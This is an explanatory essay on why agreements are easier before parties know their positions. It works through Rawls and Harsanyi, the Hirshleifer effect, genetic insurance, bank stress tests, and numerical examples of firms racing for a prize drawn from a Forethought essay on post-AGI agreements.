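# Veil of Ignorance Effects: Why Agreements Are Easier Before Positions Are Known

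## What it means to agree before positions are known

A veil of ignorance is a state in which the people choosing a rule do not know how they will fare under it. The philosopher John Rawls named the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he used it to work out what fair institutions would look like. Economists had used versions of it since the 1940s, some to say what impartial judgment requires and others to explain how people with opposed interests can agree on a constitution. The second use draws on the common observation that parties often agree on a rule more easily while none of them can tell who will win under it.

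A party's position is the role it ends up in, such as winner or loser, leader or laggard, plaintiff or defendant. Behind a complete veil, which exists only in thought experiments, the parties know nothing about themselves. Real negotiators are behind a partial veil. They know who they are, how much money they have and a good deal about their chances, but are unsure which position they will end up in.

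### Two firms and one prize

Two firms are racing to develop a technology that only one of them will control. The winner will hold 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. A mediator offers them a contract that gives each firm 5,000, whoever wins. While the race is even, both firms have good reason to sign. Months later, one firm has pulled ahead, and everyone puts its chance of winning at 99%. The mediator offers the same contract again, and the leader turns it down.

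The figures come from *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay's example is a race between the United States and China, but the arithmetic is the same for firms.

Each firm's disagreement outcome is what it gets if nobody signs, which here is a gamble between 10,000 units of resources and 1 unit. Economists value a gamble by giving each result a utility, a number for how good it is for the party concerned, and averaging the utilities weighted by probability. Forethought takes utility to be the base-10 logarithm of resources, so 1 unit has a utility of 0, 100 units a utility of 2, and 10,000 units a utility of 4. An even race is worth half of 4 plus half of 0, which is 2.

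A sure 100 units also has a utility of 2, so 100 is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount a party values as much as the gamble. To avoid the uncertainty, these firms would accept far less than the race's average payout of about 5,000. They are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Risk aversion follows from a utility function that flattens as wealth grows. Here, going from 1 unit to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 10,000. A firm indifferent to risk would value the even race at about 5,000 and gain nothing from splitting the prize.

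The surplus is what remains of the 10,000-unit prize after each firm receives its certainty equivalent of having no deal. If the first firm's chance of winning is p, its certainty equivalent is 10^(4p) and its rival's is 10^(4(1−p)). In the even race, each certainty equivalent is 100 units, so the surplus is 9,800. When one firm has a 99% chance of winning, it values the race at about 9,120 units and its rival values it at 1.1, so the surplus falls to 879. The firms could still find a contract that suits both of them, but the leader would take more than nine-tenths of the prize.

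Logarithmic utility makes the firms very cautious. Forethought also works through a less risk-averse case, in which two parties face two equally likely states of the world and utility is the square root of resources. In one state the first party has 100 units and the second has 25; in the other the amounts are reversed. Each party's expected utility is 7.5, which gives a certainty equivalent of 56.25 units. If they pool everything and split it equally, each has 62.5 units in either state. The surplus is 12.5 units out of 125, or 10% of the total, compared with 98% in the even race. Both parties still gain from the deal, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how much they dislike risk.

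Economists also distinguish three moments at which parties might sign. Ex ante, before anyone has learned anything, each firm values the race at 100 units. At the interim stage, each party has learned its own facts and nobody else's. Suppose the first firm's prototype privately passes a test, and the firm now puts its chance of winning at 90%. It values the race at 3,981 units, while its rival, which still thinks the odds are even, values it at 100. Ex post, everyone knows everything, and one firm has 10,000 units while the other has 1.

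A contract can look good at one stage and bad at another. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) compared six meanings of "efficient" that differ partly in when people's welfare is judged. The firm that wins and hands over half its prize will wish ex post that it had never signed, just as a householder whose house never burned down would have been better off without insurance, but neither made a mistake ex ante.

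### Three veils

Rawls asks readers to imagine parties who must choose the basic principles of their society without knowing their class, race, gender, talents, religious convictions or aims in life. They do know general facts about economics, psychology and the other sciences. Rawls argues that such parties would follow maximin, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* sets out his reasons: the choice fixes everyone's prospects for life, nobody can renegotiate it, and the parties have no basis for estimating where they will end up. They would therefore insist on equal basic liberties, fair opportunities and a decent minimum for all. Rawls also argues, partly on other grounds, that they would permit economic inequalities only where these benefit the worst-off.

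The economist John Harsanyi had already reached a different answer. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, trace it to a few lines in a 1953 paper. In a society of n people, Harsanyi's chooser has a 1/n chance of landing in each place. The chooser's expected utility is therefore the sum of everyone's utilities divided by n, which is the average utility. A chooser who maximises expected utility picks the society with the highest average. In 1955 Harsanyi restated the argument and added that the chooser must imagine taking on each person's tastes as well as their circumstances.

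Take two societies of three people, with utilities of 9, 9 and 0 in the first and 5, 5 and 5 in the second. Harsanyi's chooser compares an average of 6 with an average of 5 and picks the first. A chooser who follows maximin compares 0 with 5 and picks the second. (Rawls himself reckons in liberties, opportunities and income rather than utility, but the contrast holds.)

In 1975 Harsanyi replied to Rawls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, arguing that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In an example Rawls himself had given, a follower of maximin chooses a gamble between 0.001 and 1 over one between 0 and 1,000, because the worst outcome is slightly better. Rawls conceded that the rule is a poor guide to most choices and defended it only for a choice as grave and final as the one made behind the veil of ignorance.

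Harsanyi's argument has gaps of its own. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, notes that not knowing one's place is different from having equal odds of every place. Moving from the first to the second requires the principle that one should treat possibilities as equally likely when one has no reason to favour any of them, which philosophers have disputed since Laplace. Two observers might also compare other people's lives differently and so compute different averages. Mongin concludes that the argument does not fully justify the move from impartiality to utilitarianism.

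Rawls and Harsanyi differ, but agreement comes easily in both accounts because the parties have nothing left to bargain over. Critics of Rawls complained that his parties are so alike that one person could do the choosing alone. His defenders answer that the parties still exchange a commitment to live by the principles once the veil lifts, and that they may choose only principles they could honestly keep. Even so, the agreement follows from how Rawls set up the exercise. He was clear that it is a thought experiment for testing principles, so it does not predict what negotiators will do.

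The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock offered something like a forecast in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They describe self-interested people who know who they are and are choosing a voting rule for a long series of later decisions, but cannot tell on which of those decisions they will be in the majority. Each expects to win some and lose some, so each has a selfish reason to want a rule that works well for the average member. Buchanan and Tullock compare them to players settling the rules of a game before it starts, who can discuss what would make a good game because nobody yet knows which rule will help them in a particular round.

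Such people would prefer a rule rigged in their own favour only if they could foresee which issues will come up and how each would turn out under the rival rules, and expected their gains on some issues to outweigh their losses on the rest. They would also have to persuade everyone else to agree. Buchanan and Tullock think this combination is rare, but they acknowledge that their argument fails where society divides into lasting blocs and one is clearly dominant. Members of that bloc have no economic reason to accept rules that give the others an equal say. The firm with a 99% chance of winning is in a similar position.

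Rawls and Harsanyi built moral devices that evidence about how people behave could not refute, whereas Buchanan and Tullock made a claim about behaviour that could turn out false. Experimenters have since put choices of this kind to people in laboratories, but it is still unclear how far the claim holds. *Rules for Non-Radicals*, Econlib's 2023 review of a later book by Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan, accepts that uncertainty increases the scope for agreement on rules but calls it an open question whether the increase is enough for unanimity.

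The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, draws a related distinction between veils that keep people from knowing who they are and veils that keep them from knowing which side a decision will favour. Rawls's veil is of the first type, but working constitutions mostly have to rely on the second.

The wording of a contract affects how much a partial veil hides. If the two evenly matched firms consider only contracts that refer to "the winner" and "the loser", each has an even chance of being either, like Harsanyi's chooser in a society of two. A self-interested firm will then favour the contract with the highest average utility, which is 3.7 for equal shares against 2 for winner-takes-all. If contracts can name the firms, even odds still guarantee that some deal is better for both than racing, but the firms must bargain over its terms. Either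 firm would accept anything above 100 units rather than race, so they can still disagree over whether the first firm should get 3,000 or 7,000.

### Shared and one-sided ignorance

Most results about early agreement assume that all parties are uncertain about the same thing and assign the same odds to each outcome. The effects are quite different when only one side is uncertain.

Suppose the race looks even from outside, but the first firm has privately learned how its own project is going. It offers to drop out in return for 30 units. With the utilities above, a firm would accept so little only if it put its own chance of winning below 37%. The rival can work this out, so it now puts its own chance at 63% or more, and the least it would accept instead of racing rises from 100 units to over 330. If the first firm has good news instead, it holds out for more, and the rival cannot tell whether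 the project is strong or the firm is bluffing. Each firm has to work out what the other's offers reveal, and deals that would have helped both can fail.

This differs from a race with lopsided odds. When everyone knew that the leader had a 99% chance of winning, the surplus was small, but neither firm had private information. Shared knowledge causes a different problem, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. Public news that arrives before the parties have signed a contract eliminates risk-sharing that would have benefited them all.

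The deciding factor is whether the parties sign before or after they learn their positions. Rasmusen's (2005) lecture slides, *Mechanism Design and Post-Contractual Hidden Knowledge*, describe contracts that people sign while they all have the same information, although one of them will later see something the other cannot. This private information comes too late to affect whether they sign, but the contract's terms must still allow for it. Crawford's (1985) *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* studies how private information interacts with the timing of commitment.

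### Reasons for and against agreeing early

Agreement might be easier before positions are known partly because parties who dislike risk can insure one another while the outcome is still uncertain. They also have no private information yet, so they have nothing to hide or to suspect others of hiding. Nobody has taken a side, so self-serving bias hasn't begun to shift anyone's sense of what is fair in their own favor. And because each party could end up in any position, each has a selfish reason to choose a rule that is tolerable from all of them.

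Other forces make early agreement harder. A party that cannot tell whether a rule will ruin it may prefer to have no rule. Confidence can also eliminate the gains from a deal. If each of the two firms believes it has a 95% chance of winning, each will want at least 6,310 units, and together those demands exceed the prize of 10,000. People may also sign away things they do not yet understand. Forethought gives the example of the vouchers for shares of national wealth that the Russian government gave its citizens in the 1990s, which most of them sold almost at once for trivial sums. Finally, the agreement may be hard to enforce, because after the race the winner holds all 10,000 units and owes half of them to a rival that may have no means of collecting.

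## How public information destroys the gains from sharing risk

Two farmers can insure each other against the weather only while neither knows what the weather will be. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely. One farm yields 100 units of corn in a wet year and 25 in a dry year, and the other does the reverse. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the corn they end up with.

These are the numbers from Forethought's square-root example, so each farmer expects a utility of 7.5 from farming alone. Pooling the harvests gives each farmer 62.5 units in any weather, for a utility of 7.91. Those 62.5 units are 6.25 more than the certainty equivalent of farming alone.

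### A forecast before the deal

Suppose the radio broadcasts a perfect forecast before the farmers have met. If the year will be wet, the wet-year farmer knows that 100 units are coming and has no reason to swap them for 62.5. The other farmer wants to pool but has nothing to offer in return. The day before the broadcast, each farmer is therefore back to an even chance of a utility of 10 or 5, which gives an expected utility of 7.5. The total harvest is still 125 units, but the farmers have lost the chance to share it. Each would have given up as much as 6.25 units to prevent the broadcast.

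An imperfect forecast destroys part of the gain from pooling risk. After a forecast of rain that is right nine times out of ten, the wet-year farmer expects a harvest of 92.5 units and the dry-year farmer 32.5. They can still insure the remaining one-in-ten risk at fair odds. If they do, each swaps an uncertain harvest for its average, which gives them utilities of 9.62 and 5.70. Before the forecast is broadcast, neither farmer knows which utility they will get, so each expects about 7.66, and roughly three-fifths of the gain from pooling is lost.

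| Accuracy of the forecast | Corn for the favoured farmer | Corn for the other farmer | Expected utility before the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 62.5 | 62.5 | 7.91 |
| 60% | 70 | 55 | 7.89 |
| 75% | 81.25 | 43.75 | 7.81 |
| 90% | 92.5 | 32.5 | 7.66 |
| 100% | 100 | 25 | 7.50 |

The farmers' loss grows faster than the forecast's accuracy. A forecast that is right 60% of the time removes less than 4% of what they could have gained by sharing risk.

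### Hirshleifer's exchange economy

This is called the Hirshleifer effect, after the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, credits Jacques Drèze with noticing earlier that information could have a negative value, and Hirshleifer with putting the point into a model of a whole economy. Hirshleifer was mainly interested in inventors. He wanted to show that the profits from knowing something first could push them to do too much research, whereas the usual view was that they do too little because others capture much of the benefit.

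Everyone in his model has 100 units of corn today and will harvest either 200 or 80 next year, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. A person's utility is the sum of the logarithms of the corn they eat in each of the two years. People can trade claims to next year's corn that pay out only if the harvest is good, or only if it is bad. A claim to one unit costs 0.3 units of today's corn if it pays out after a good harvest, and 0.5 if it pays out after a bad one. Because everyone is identical, nobody wants to trade at these prices.

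One person then learns in secret that the harvest will be good. That person's claim to 80 units of bad-harvest corn is now worthless, but nobody else knows this, so it still sells for 40 units of today's corn. Those 40 units buy another 133 units of good-harvest corn, for a total of 333. If the secret news is of a bad harvest, the person can instead sell the claim to 200 units of good-harvest corn and end up with 200 units of bad-harvest corn rather than 80. Averaged over the two cases, the secret information is worth as much as having 40% more corn in both years. A bolder trader could put everything into the right claims, publicise the news and wait for prices to move, which would be worth almost as much as having twice the corn.

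If everyone hears the news at once, the price of good-harvest corn jumps from 0.3 to 0.5 and bad-harvest corn becomes worthless. Nobody can sell bad-harvest corn to a neighbour who has heard the same news, so everyone eats what they would have eaten anyway. The secret trader's profit had come entirely at other people's expense. Hirshleifer concludes that the community should pay nothing for the forecast.

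Public news does harm only when people's endowments differ, as the farmers' do, because identical people have no risks to swap. If the news arrives before they trade, it enriches those who happen to hold claims on the harvest that will come in and impoverishes the rest, and nobody knows in advance which group they will be in. Risk-averse people would therefore pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading.

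### The same forecast after the deal

Suppose the farmers sign their pooling contract on Monday and the perfect forecast comes out on Tuesday. As long as the contract holds, each will still receive 62.5 units, so expected utility stays at 7.91. The farmer with the good news may regret signing, but the two have no reason to trade again, because neither has any risk left to pass on.

Hirshleifer regarded this as the more realistic case, since people trade all the time and news comes out all the time. Marshall, whom Hatchondo quotes, put the rule generally: news does no harm if people have insured against it beforehand, and does harm if it arrives before they can. That suits financial markets better than one-off negotiations. Farmers can buy a futures contract on any working day, whereas two firms in a race may have no agreement at all until somebody drafts one, and by then they may know who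 is ahead. (News about rivals in a race to build AI also affects how hard they race, which the farmers' weather forecast does not.)

Interest-rate changes provide a little evidence on how the timing of public information affects insurance. Since 1994 the US Federal Reserve has usually announced changes on dates it publishes in advance, but it made surprise cuts in January and April 2001. Hatchondo describes a study by Banerjee and Seccia, who found unusually heavy trading in interest-rate futures the day before scheduled meetings but not before the surprise cuts. If some of that extra trading is insurance against a rate change, the surprise cuts came before people could buy it. Banerjee and Seccia could not observe how much was insurance and how much was betting, so they concluded only that the surprises might have done harm.

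### When better information hurts everyone

Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, showed that better information makes everyone worse off if the economy has a representative agent, meaning that its total demand is the same as that of one imaginary person who owns everything. Schlee also found that better information typically hurts everyone when some people are indifferent to risk or when total wealth is not at risk. The farmers are an example of the last case because their combined harvest is always 125 units.

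Someone who owned both farms would harvest 125 units in any weather and so would not care about the forecast, but each actual farmer would pay to suppress it. An economist who modelled only the single owner would therefore wrongly conclude that the forecast was harmless.

These results assume that people can trade what they have but cannot invest it to produce more. In a second version of his model, Hirshleifer lets each person give up one unit of corn today to grow 2.5 more next year, but they must choose in advance whether to prepare for a good harvest or a bad one. At the original prices, everyone prepares for a bad harvest, because extra corn is worth more then. If they all learn that the harvest will be good, they prepare for that instead, and their investment isn't wasted. Secret news doesn't prevent this waste, because a person who alone knows that the harvest will be good still invests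 for a bad one, since the resulting claims sell for more.

The farmers might also be able to adapt. Suppose a farmer who expects unsuitable weather can plant a hardier crop at no extra cost and harvest 40 units instead of 25. With a perfect forecast and no contract, each farmer has an expected utility of 8.16, compared with 7.91 from pooling without a forecast. The forecast makes them better off, even though it prevents the deal, whenever the hardier crop yields more than about 34 units. They do better still if they sign the contract before hearing the forecast. They then share 140 units and each has a utility of 8.37, provided that the farmer with the unsuitable land still plants the hardier crop when half the extra corn goes to someone else.

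*The Two Faces of Information* (Gaballo and Ordoñez, 2021) models an economy where people have no formal insurance contracts. In the model, public information helps people protect themselves (self-insurance) but prevents them from trading away risks that everyone can now see coming (market insurance). Gaballo and Ordoñez identify the conditions under which market insurance is better, and under those conditions public information makes society worse off even if it is free and precise. Withholding information does not fully solve the problem, because individuals still provide too little market insurance when they ignore its benefits to the rest of the economy.

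For the news to do harm, there must also be a deal that it can prevent. Two farmers who could never have met lose nothing by hearing the forecast. Sulganik and Zilcha likewise argue in *The Value of Information* that more information is an advantage where people have no markets for sharing risk, such as futures or life insurance markets.

Most real markets are incomplete, meaning that people can insure against some risks but not others. *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets* (Gottardi and Rahi, 2012) gives an example with two people and two shocks, each of which causes one person a loss and the other an equal gain. They can trade only two assets. Before any news, they can insure against part of shock A but none of shock B, because the trade that would protect them against B depends on how A turns out.

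If they learn the outcome of B before trading, both are better off, because they could never insure B and can now insure A completely. If they learn the outcome of A, they lose the cover they had but can insure B completely. With one choice of asset payoffs, they already get 90% of the possible gain from insuring A, so news about A hurts them both unless shock B is at least 95% as large as shock A. Gottardi and Rahi prove that in almost any economy whose markets are incomplete enough, some change in public information would benefit everyone and another would harm everyone. Whether news is harmful therefore depends on which risks people could have insured without it.

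People who disagree about the odds may want public information even when it is a waste. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run and has a social value of only $5, from identifying the faster horse for breeding. An owner who is sure of winning $90 in bets would not pay the full cost alone, but several owners who are each sure of winning would gladly share it. Similarly, two farmers who each felt certain of good weather would welcome the forecast.

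Public information can also help when people disagree. In Hatchondo's model, people who have had bad luck assume that many others have too. They conclude that prices are low because others are selling in distress, so they keep risky assets that they would be better off selling to richer people. More precise information brings people's beliefs closer together and can revive this trade.

### Genetic tests and health insurance

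Someone who does not know their genetic risk can buy health insurance at a price based on the average. If they take a test and insurers can see the result, the price may rise or fall depending on what it shows. Hatchondo cites a survey by Lerman and colleagues of people whose relatives had hereditary breast and ovarian cancer linked to the BRCA1 gene. Of those interviewed, 57% turned down a free test for the mutation, and one reason they gave was that they might lose their health insurance. It is unclear how many would have taken the test if their insurance had been safe.

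The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed in 1994 that people buy insurance against a bad result before they take a genetic test, and he restated the idea in Marginal Revolution's *Genetic Insurance* (2024). Buyers would pay a small fee, and those who tested positive would receive enough money to cover the expected costs of the disease or to buy health insurance at the new, higher price. Like the farmers who sign on Monday, they could then use the information for treatment and planning without bearing the financial risk. They would have to buy the policy before the test because nobody would sell it cheaply to someone who already knew the result was bad.

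Many governments instead restrict what insurers may ask or use. This protects people from a higher price after a bad result, but it lets those with bad news buy cover at the average price, which drives that price up. Economists call this adverse selection. Dionne and Rothschild (2014) explain that letting insurers sort people by risk can reduce adverse selection but can also remove the implicit insurance people had against being moved into a costlier group.

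Bardey, De Donder and Mantilla (2017), in *How is the Trade-off between Adverse Selection and Discrimination Risk Affected*, compared two such rules in a laboratory. Under a disclosure duty, which they attribute to Germany, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, people who have taken a test must show insurers the result. Under a consent law, as in the Netherlands and Switzerland, they may withhold it. The 67 participants, economics students in Toulouse, each received a sealed envelope containing a green or a red card. The cards stood for low or high genetic risk, but the experimenters did not mention health. Participants chose between a sure payment and opening the envelope, which led to a gamble.

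More participants opened the envelope under the consent law than under the disclosure duty, where most left it sealed even when the test was cheap. Bardey and colleagues take this as a sign that people are very sensitive to the risk of a higher premium. The payoffs weaken that evidence, because even a participant who did not mind risk would have left the envelope sealed under the disclosure duty. With the cheapest test, opening it led to 31.2 or 16.4 with equal odds, an average of 23.8, while leaving it sealed paid a sure 24. At higher test costs, the gamble was worse.

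Goodwill seems a poor substitute for insurance. In another experiment, Mimra, Nemitz and Waibel (2019, *Voluntary pooling of genetic risk*) offered participants group insurance that would combine their genetic risks. Some were willing to pay for pooling out of concern for others, but this willingness varied widely between people, and little pooling emerged in any version of the experiment.

### Bank stress tests

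A bank regulator runs a stress test to estimate which banks could survive a severe shock, and must then decide how much to publish. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) models that decision. Disclosure can destroy banks' opportunities to share risk, but sometimes banks can share risk only if the regulator discloses some information.

Suppose investors will fund a bank only if they expect its assets to be worth at least 8. In normal times, three banks have assets worth 12, 9 and 6. Investors who cannot tell them apart expect 9 from each and fund them all, but if the values were disclosed, they would stop funding the weakest. Before the banks are tested, any of them might turn out to be the weak one, so keeping the results secret insures all three against losing their funding.

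In a crisis the assets are worth 10, 7 and 4. The average is now 7, so without disclosure nobody gets funding. If the regulator names only the weakest bank, the other two average 8.5 and both survive. Full disclosure would save only the strongest. In a 2015 version of the paper, Goldstein and Leitner found the same pattern in their model, with no disclosure best in normal times and partial disclosure best in bad times. The later version adds cases where the best policy is full disclosure or a complicated rule that does not simply separate strong banks from weak ones. These results are all theoretical, and a regulator applying them would have to know whether times were normal or bad.

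### Evidence from experimental markets

The farmers' arithmetic implies that accurate public forecasts will do more harm than vague ones. *Immediate Disclosure or Secrecy?* (Ackert, Church and Gillette, 2001) describes laboratory asset markets relevant to this prediction. In some markets, traders heard no announcement before they began, while in others they heard one about the state of the world that was right either 60% or 90% of the time.

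The less reliable announcement did the damage. Ackert and colleagues found that traders overreacted to it and underreacted to the more reliable one. When the announcement left a lot of uncertainty, prices swung more and the assets were less likely to end up with the traders who valued them most. The Hirshleifer effect cannot easily explain this, since a 60% forecast leaves nearly all the gains from sharing risk intact, and the traders seem to have lost out because they misread the announcement.

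People may also value insurance more when they are unsure of the odds. The square-root formula does not capture this because it treats a known 50% risk the same as an uncertain risk that averages 50%. *On Information and the Demand for Insurance* (Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial, 2020) reports two large surveys and a laboratory experiment in which people would pay more for insurance when the risk was uncertain than when they knew it. News about the odds could therefore weaken demand for a deal even if it favoured neither side.

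## How risk aversion and the odds set the value of an early deal

The farmers lose their deal in a single broadcast, but in the two firms' race for 10,000 units, news about who is ahead comes out gradually, and the value of a deal changes whenever the odds do. In the appendix to his essay for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse calculated how much it changes.

### What each firm will accept

The leader's expected utility from racing is 4p, where p is its chance of winning, which gives the certainty equivalents of 10^(4p) and 10^(4(1−p)) used earlier. The surplus is therefore:

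surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p))

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader will accept | Least the rival will accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 60% | 251 | 40 | 9,709 |
| 70% | 631 | 16 | 9,353 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The surplus falls by less than 5% when the leader's chance rises from 50% to 70%, but by more than 5,000 units when that chance rises from 90% to 99%. On these figures, the firms can gain from a deal even if they know something about their positions, as long as they aren't nearly certain of them.

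As the odds become more uneven, an equal split becomes impossible before a deal does. The leader will accept 5,000 units as long as 4p, where p is its chance of winning, is below the logarithm of 5,000. That logarithm is about 3.7, so p must be below about 92.5%. The same calculation for the rival gives a lower limit of about 7.5%, and both firms will accept an even split between those limits. Beyond either limit, the firm more likely to win will insist on more than half the prize, but a deal is still possible because the surplus at the limit is about half the prize.

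### Why the surplus tends to shrink

Moorhouse shows that the surplus shrinks on average as news arrives, whatever the starting odds. A laggard might still hope to get a better deal by waiting, because news can bring the odds closer to even as well as push them apart.

His argument begins with the fact that fair beliefs do not drift. If the firms expected next month's news to raise the leader's chance on average, they would already have raised their estimate. The average of next month's possible odds must therefore equal today's odds. (Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.)

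Suppose the leader has an 80% chance and will test a prototype next month. A pass would raise its chance to 90%, a failure would lower it to 70%, and the two results are equally likely. A pass would reduce the surplus by 2,392 units and a failure would increase it by 944, so the average surplus would fall from 8,409 units today to 7,685 after the test.

The loss is larger than the gain because the surplus is concave in the odds, which means its graph bends downward everywhere. On such a curve, the average of two points lies below the curve. News that moves the odds therefore lowers the surplus on average, although a particular piece of news may raise it.

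The argument assumes that both firms believe the same odds, so it does not cover firms that are each confident of winning. It also fixes the prize at 10,000 units. If the prize might grow, waiting can be the better choice. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman study groups that bargain over a surplus whose future size is uncertain. In theory, a group that needs everyone's consent never settles too early, but a group that decides by majority may, because members of the current majority could be left out of a later one. Their laboratory experiment supported both predictions.

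### Who gains by waiting

A smaller surplus need not hurt both firms. Suppose they always give each firm its certainty equivalent and then split the surplus equally. At 80%, the leader gets 5,789 units and the rival 4,211. If they wait for the test, the leader will get 6,989 after a pass or 5,308 after a failure. With logarithmic utility, it values that gamble at 6,091 units, so it would rather wait. The rival will get 3,011 after a pass or 4,692 after a failure. It values that gamble at 3,759, so it would rather sign now.

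The rival can solve this by offering the leader better terms. The leader will sign today for anything above 6,091 units, and the rival will agree to give it up to 6,241, so any figure in between leaves both better off than waiting. Forethought concludes that both sides should want to deal early even when the odds are lopsided, because the surplus that delay would destroy can be used to compensate the leader for signing early.

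The sum available for that payment is smaller than the fall in the surplus suggests. The two firms together lose about 150 units by waiting, whereas the average surplus falls by 724. The difference arises because the surplus subtracts certainty equivalents, whose average rises as the odds spread out. The leader's certainty equivalent of racing is 1,585 units today and will be either 3,981 or 631 after the test. These average 2,306, but a firm with logarithmic utility values an even gamble between them at exactly 1,585, so the test does not improve the leader's prospects in the race.

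The leader's wish to wait also depends on how the firms bargain. A common model is the Nash bargaining rule, which picks the agreement that maximises the product of the firms' gains in utility over having no deal. At 80%, this rule gives the leader about 7,848 units. After the test it would give 8,847 or 6,885, a gamble that the leader values at 7,805. Under this rule, both firms prefer to sign at once, the rival by a much wider margin.

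Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, call this property "disagreement point concavity". It requires that parties weakly prefer settling immediately, based on their expected payoffs, to waiting to learn what they would get without a deal. The race is a problem of this kind because news changes the disagreement outcome but not the prize. Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, describes a family of rules for such problems that includes Nash's and a rule that gives both parties equal gains.

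### How much caution the deal needs

All of these gains come from the firms' dislike of risk. The next table keeps the same race and changes only the utility function.

| Utility of r units | Value of an even race to each firm | Surplus at 50% | Surplus at 90% | Surplus at 99% | Odds at which both accept an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of r | 100 | 9,800 | 6,016 | 879 | 8% to 92% |
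| Square root of r | 2,550 | 4,900 | 1,763 | 193 | 30% to 70% |
| r | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% only |
| r squared | 7,071 | −4,142 | −2,649 | −950 | None |

The third row ignores the single unit that the loser keeps. Firms with linear utility are risk-neutral, so they gain nothing from splitting the prize. Firms whose utility is the square of their resources seek risk, so both would give up an even race only if an outsider added 4,142 units to the prize.

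Bossert and Peters prove a related result for extreme optimists, who judge an uncertain bargain only by the largest gain it might bring them. No bargaining rule is efficient by that standard. If they weaken the standard so that nobody may end up worse off than without a deal, some rules meet it, including dictatorship.

The surplus also depends on how much the loser is left with. If the loser had 1,000 units instead of 1, a firm with logarithmic utility would value the even race at 3,162 units, and the surplus from dividing the same 10,000 units would fall from 9,800 to 3,675.

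One cautious party is enough for a deal. If one firm is risk-neutral and the other has logarithmic utility, the first values an even race at about 5,000 units and the second at about 100, which leaves a surplus of 4,900. Forethought gives another example, in which the size of the prize is uncertain. Annie and Bob will either both receive 100 units or both receive 10, with equal odds. Annie is risk-neutral and Bob has logarithmic utility. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if the prize is large, and she agrees to pay him 8 if it is small. Her average rises from 55 units to 66, while his certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 to 35.5.

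Risk-neutral firms may still want a deal because racing costs money. If two firms would each spend 500 units on the race, calling it off saves them 1,000 in total. The saving is the same whether the leading firm's chance of winning is 50% or 99%, so they have a reason to agree before they spend the money but no particular reason to agree before they know who is ahead.

The attitudes of real firms and states to risk therefore matter. Forethought assumes that the United States and China value each doubling of their resources equally, as logarithmic utility implies, but offers no evidence for this. The assumption looks doubtful for a firm with many small shareholders. People who spread their savings over hundreds of companies hardly notice when one fails, so they would want its managers to maximise the average payout. Shareholders who own equal stakes in both racing firms have already insured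 themselves. Limited liability can even reward gambling, because the owners of a firm close to bankruptcy keep the winnings while its creditors bear most of the losses.

A founder with a whole fortune in one company has more reason to be cautious, though people who dislike risk tend not to start companies. A founder with a billion dollars may also not mind much about the difference between one billion and two. This diminishing utility favours a deal, but only if the founder wants the money for personal use. Someone who plans to give it away may think that twice as much money does twice as much good. Forethought makes the same point about people with impartial moral aims, who could profitably insure everyone else.

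States have a stronger motive for caution, because citizens cannot easily protect themselves against domination by a foreign power. But the officials who negotiate may be less cautious. A leader who expects to lose office after either an even split or a defeat has nothing to lose by racing.

Some parties may care about rank more than resources. Suppose first place has a utility of 1 and second place a utility of 0, whatever the prize. Any contract that raises one side's chance of finishing first lowers the other's by the same amount, so no contract can make both better off than the race would. A deal becomes possible if the parties can tie and do not much mind doing so. If a tie has a utility of 0.7 for both, each prefers a guaranteed tie as long as its own chance of winning is below 70%, so they can agree at any odds between 30% and 70%. If a tie has a utility of only 0.3, they can never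 agree on one, because at least one side always has a 50% or better chance of winning.

### Gains for parties who do not mind risk

Risk-neutral parties can gain from an early deal if the same resources are worth more to them in some states of the world than in others. In an example from Forethought, Ava and Ben each hold 50 units. A certain moral theory has a 10% chance of being correct, and Ava thinks each unit can do a hundred times as much good if it is. Ben values a unit the same either way.

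Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it is not. By Ava's own estimate, the expected good she can do rises from 545 to about 1,040. Ben's expected holding rises from 50 units to 50.4. Like the farmers, they must trade before they learn whether the theory is correct.

Trading with Ben can at most double Ava's impact, however much she cares about the unlikely case, because he has only 50 units to sell. In a large market, she could sell everything she holds in the likely case and buy up to ten times as much in the unlikely one. With her values, this would multiply her expected impact by about 9.2.

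A second kind of gain arises when parties share something that they can divide but cannot buy from each other. Suppose two laboratories share a telescope for a year, and neither can use the telescope without the other's consent. Each wants as many results as possible on average. There are two equally likely states, S and T. In state S, the year's observing time would produce 100 results for the first laboratory or 10 for the second. In state T, it would produce 10 for the first or 100 for the second.

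If the laboratories wait until they know the state, the Nash rule splits the time equally. They get 50 and 5 results in state S, and 5 and 50 in state T, so each averages 27.5. If they negotiate beforehand, they can agree to give the telescope for the whole year to whichever laboratory has the better use for it, and each then averages 50.

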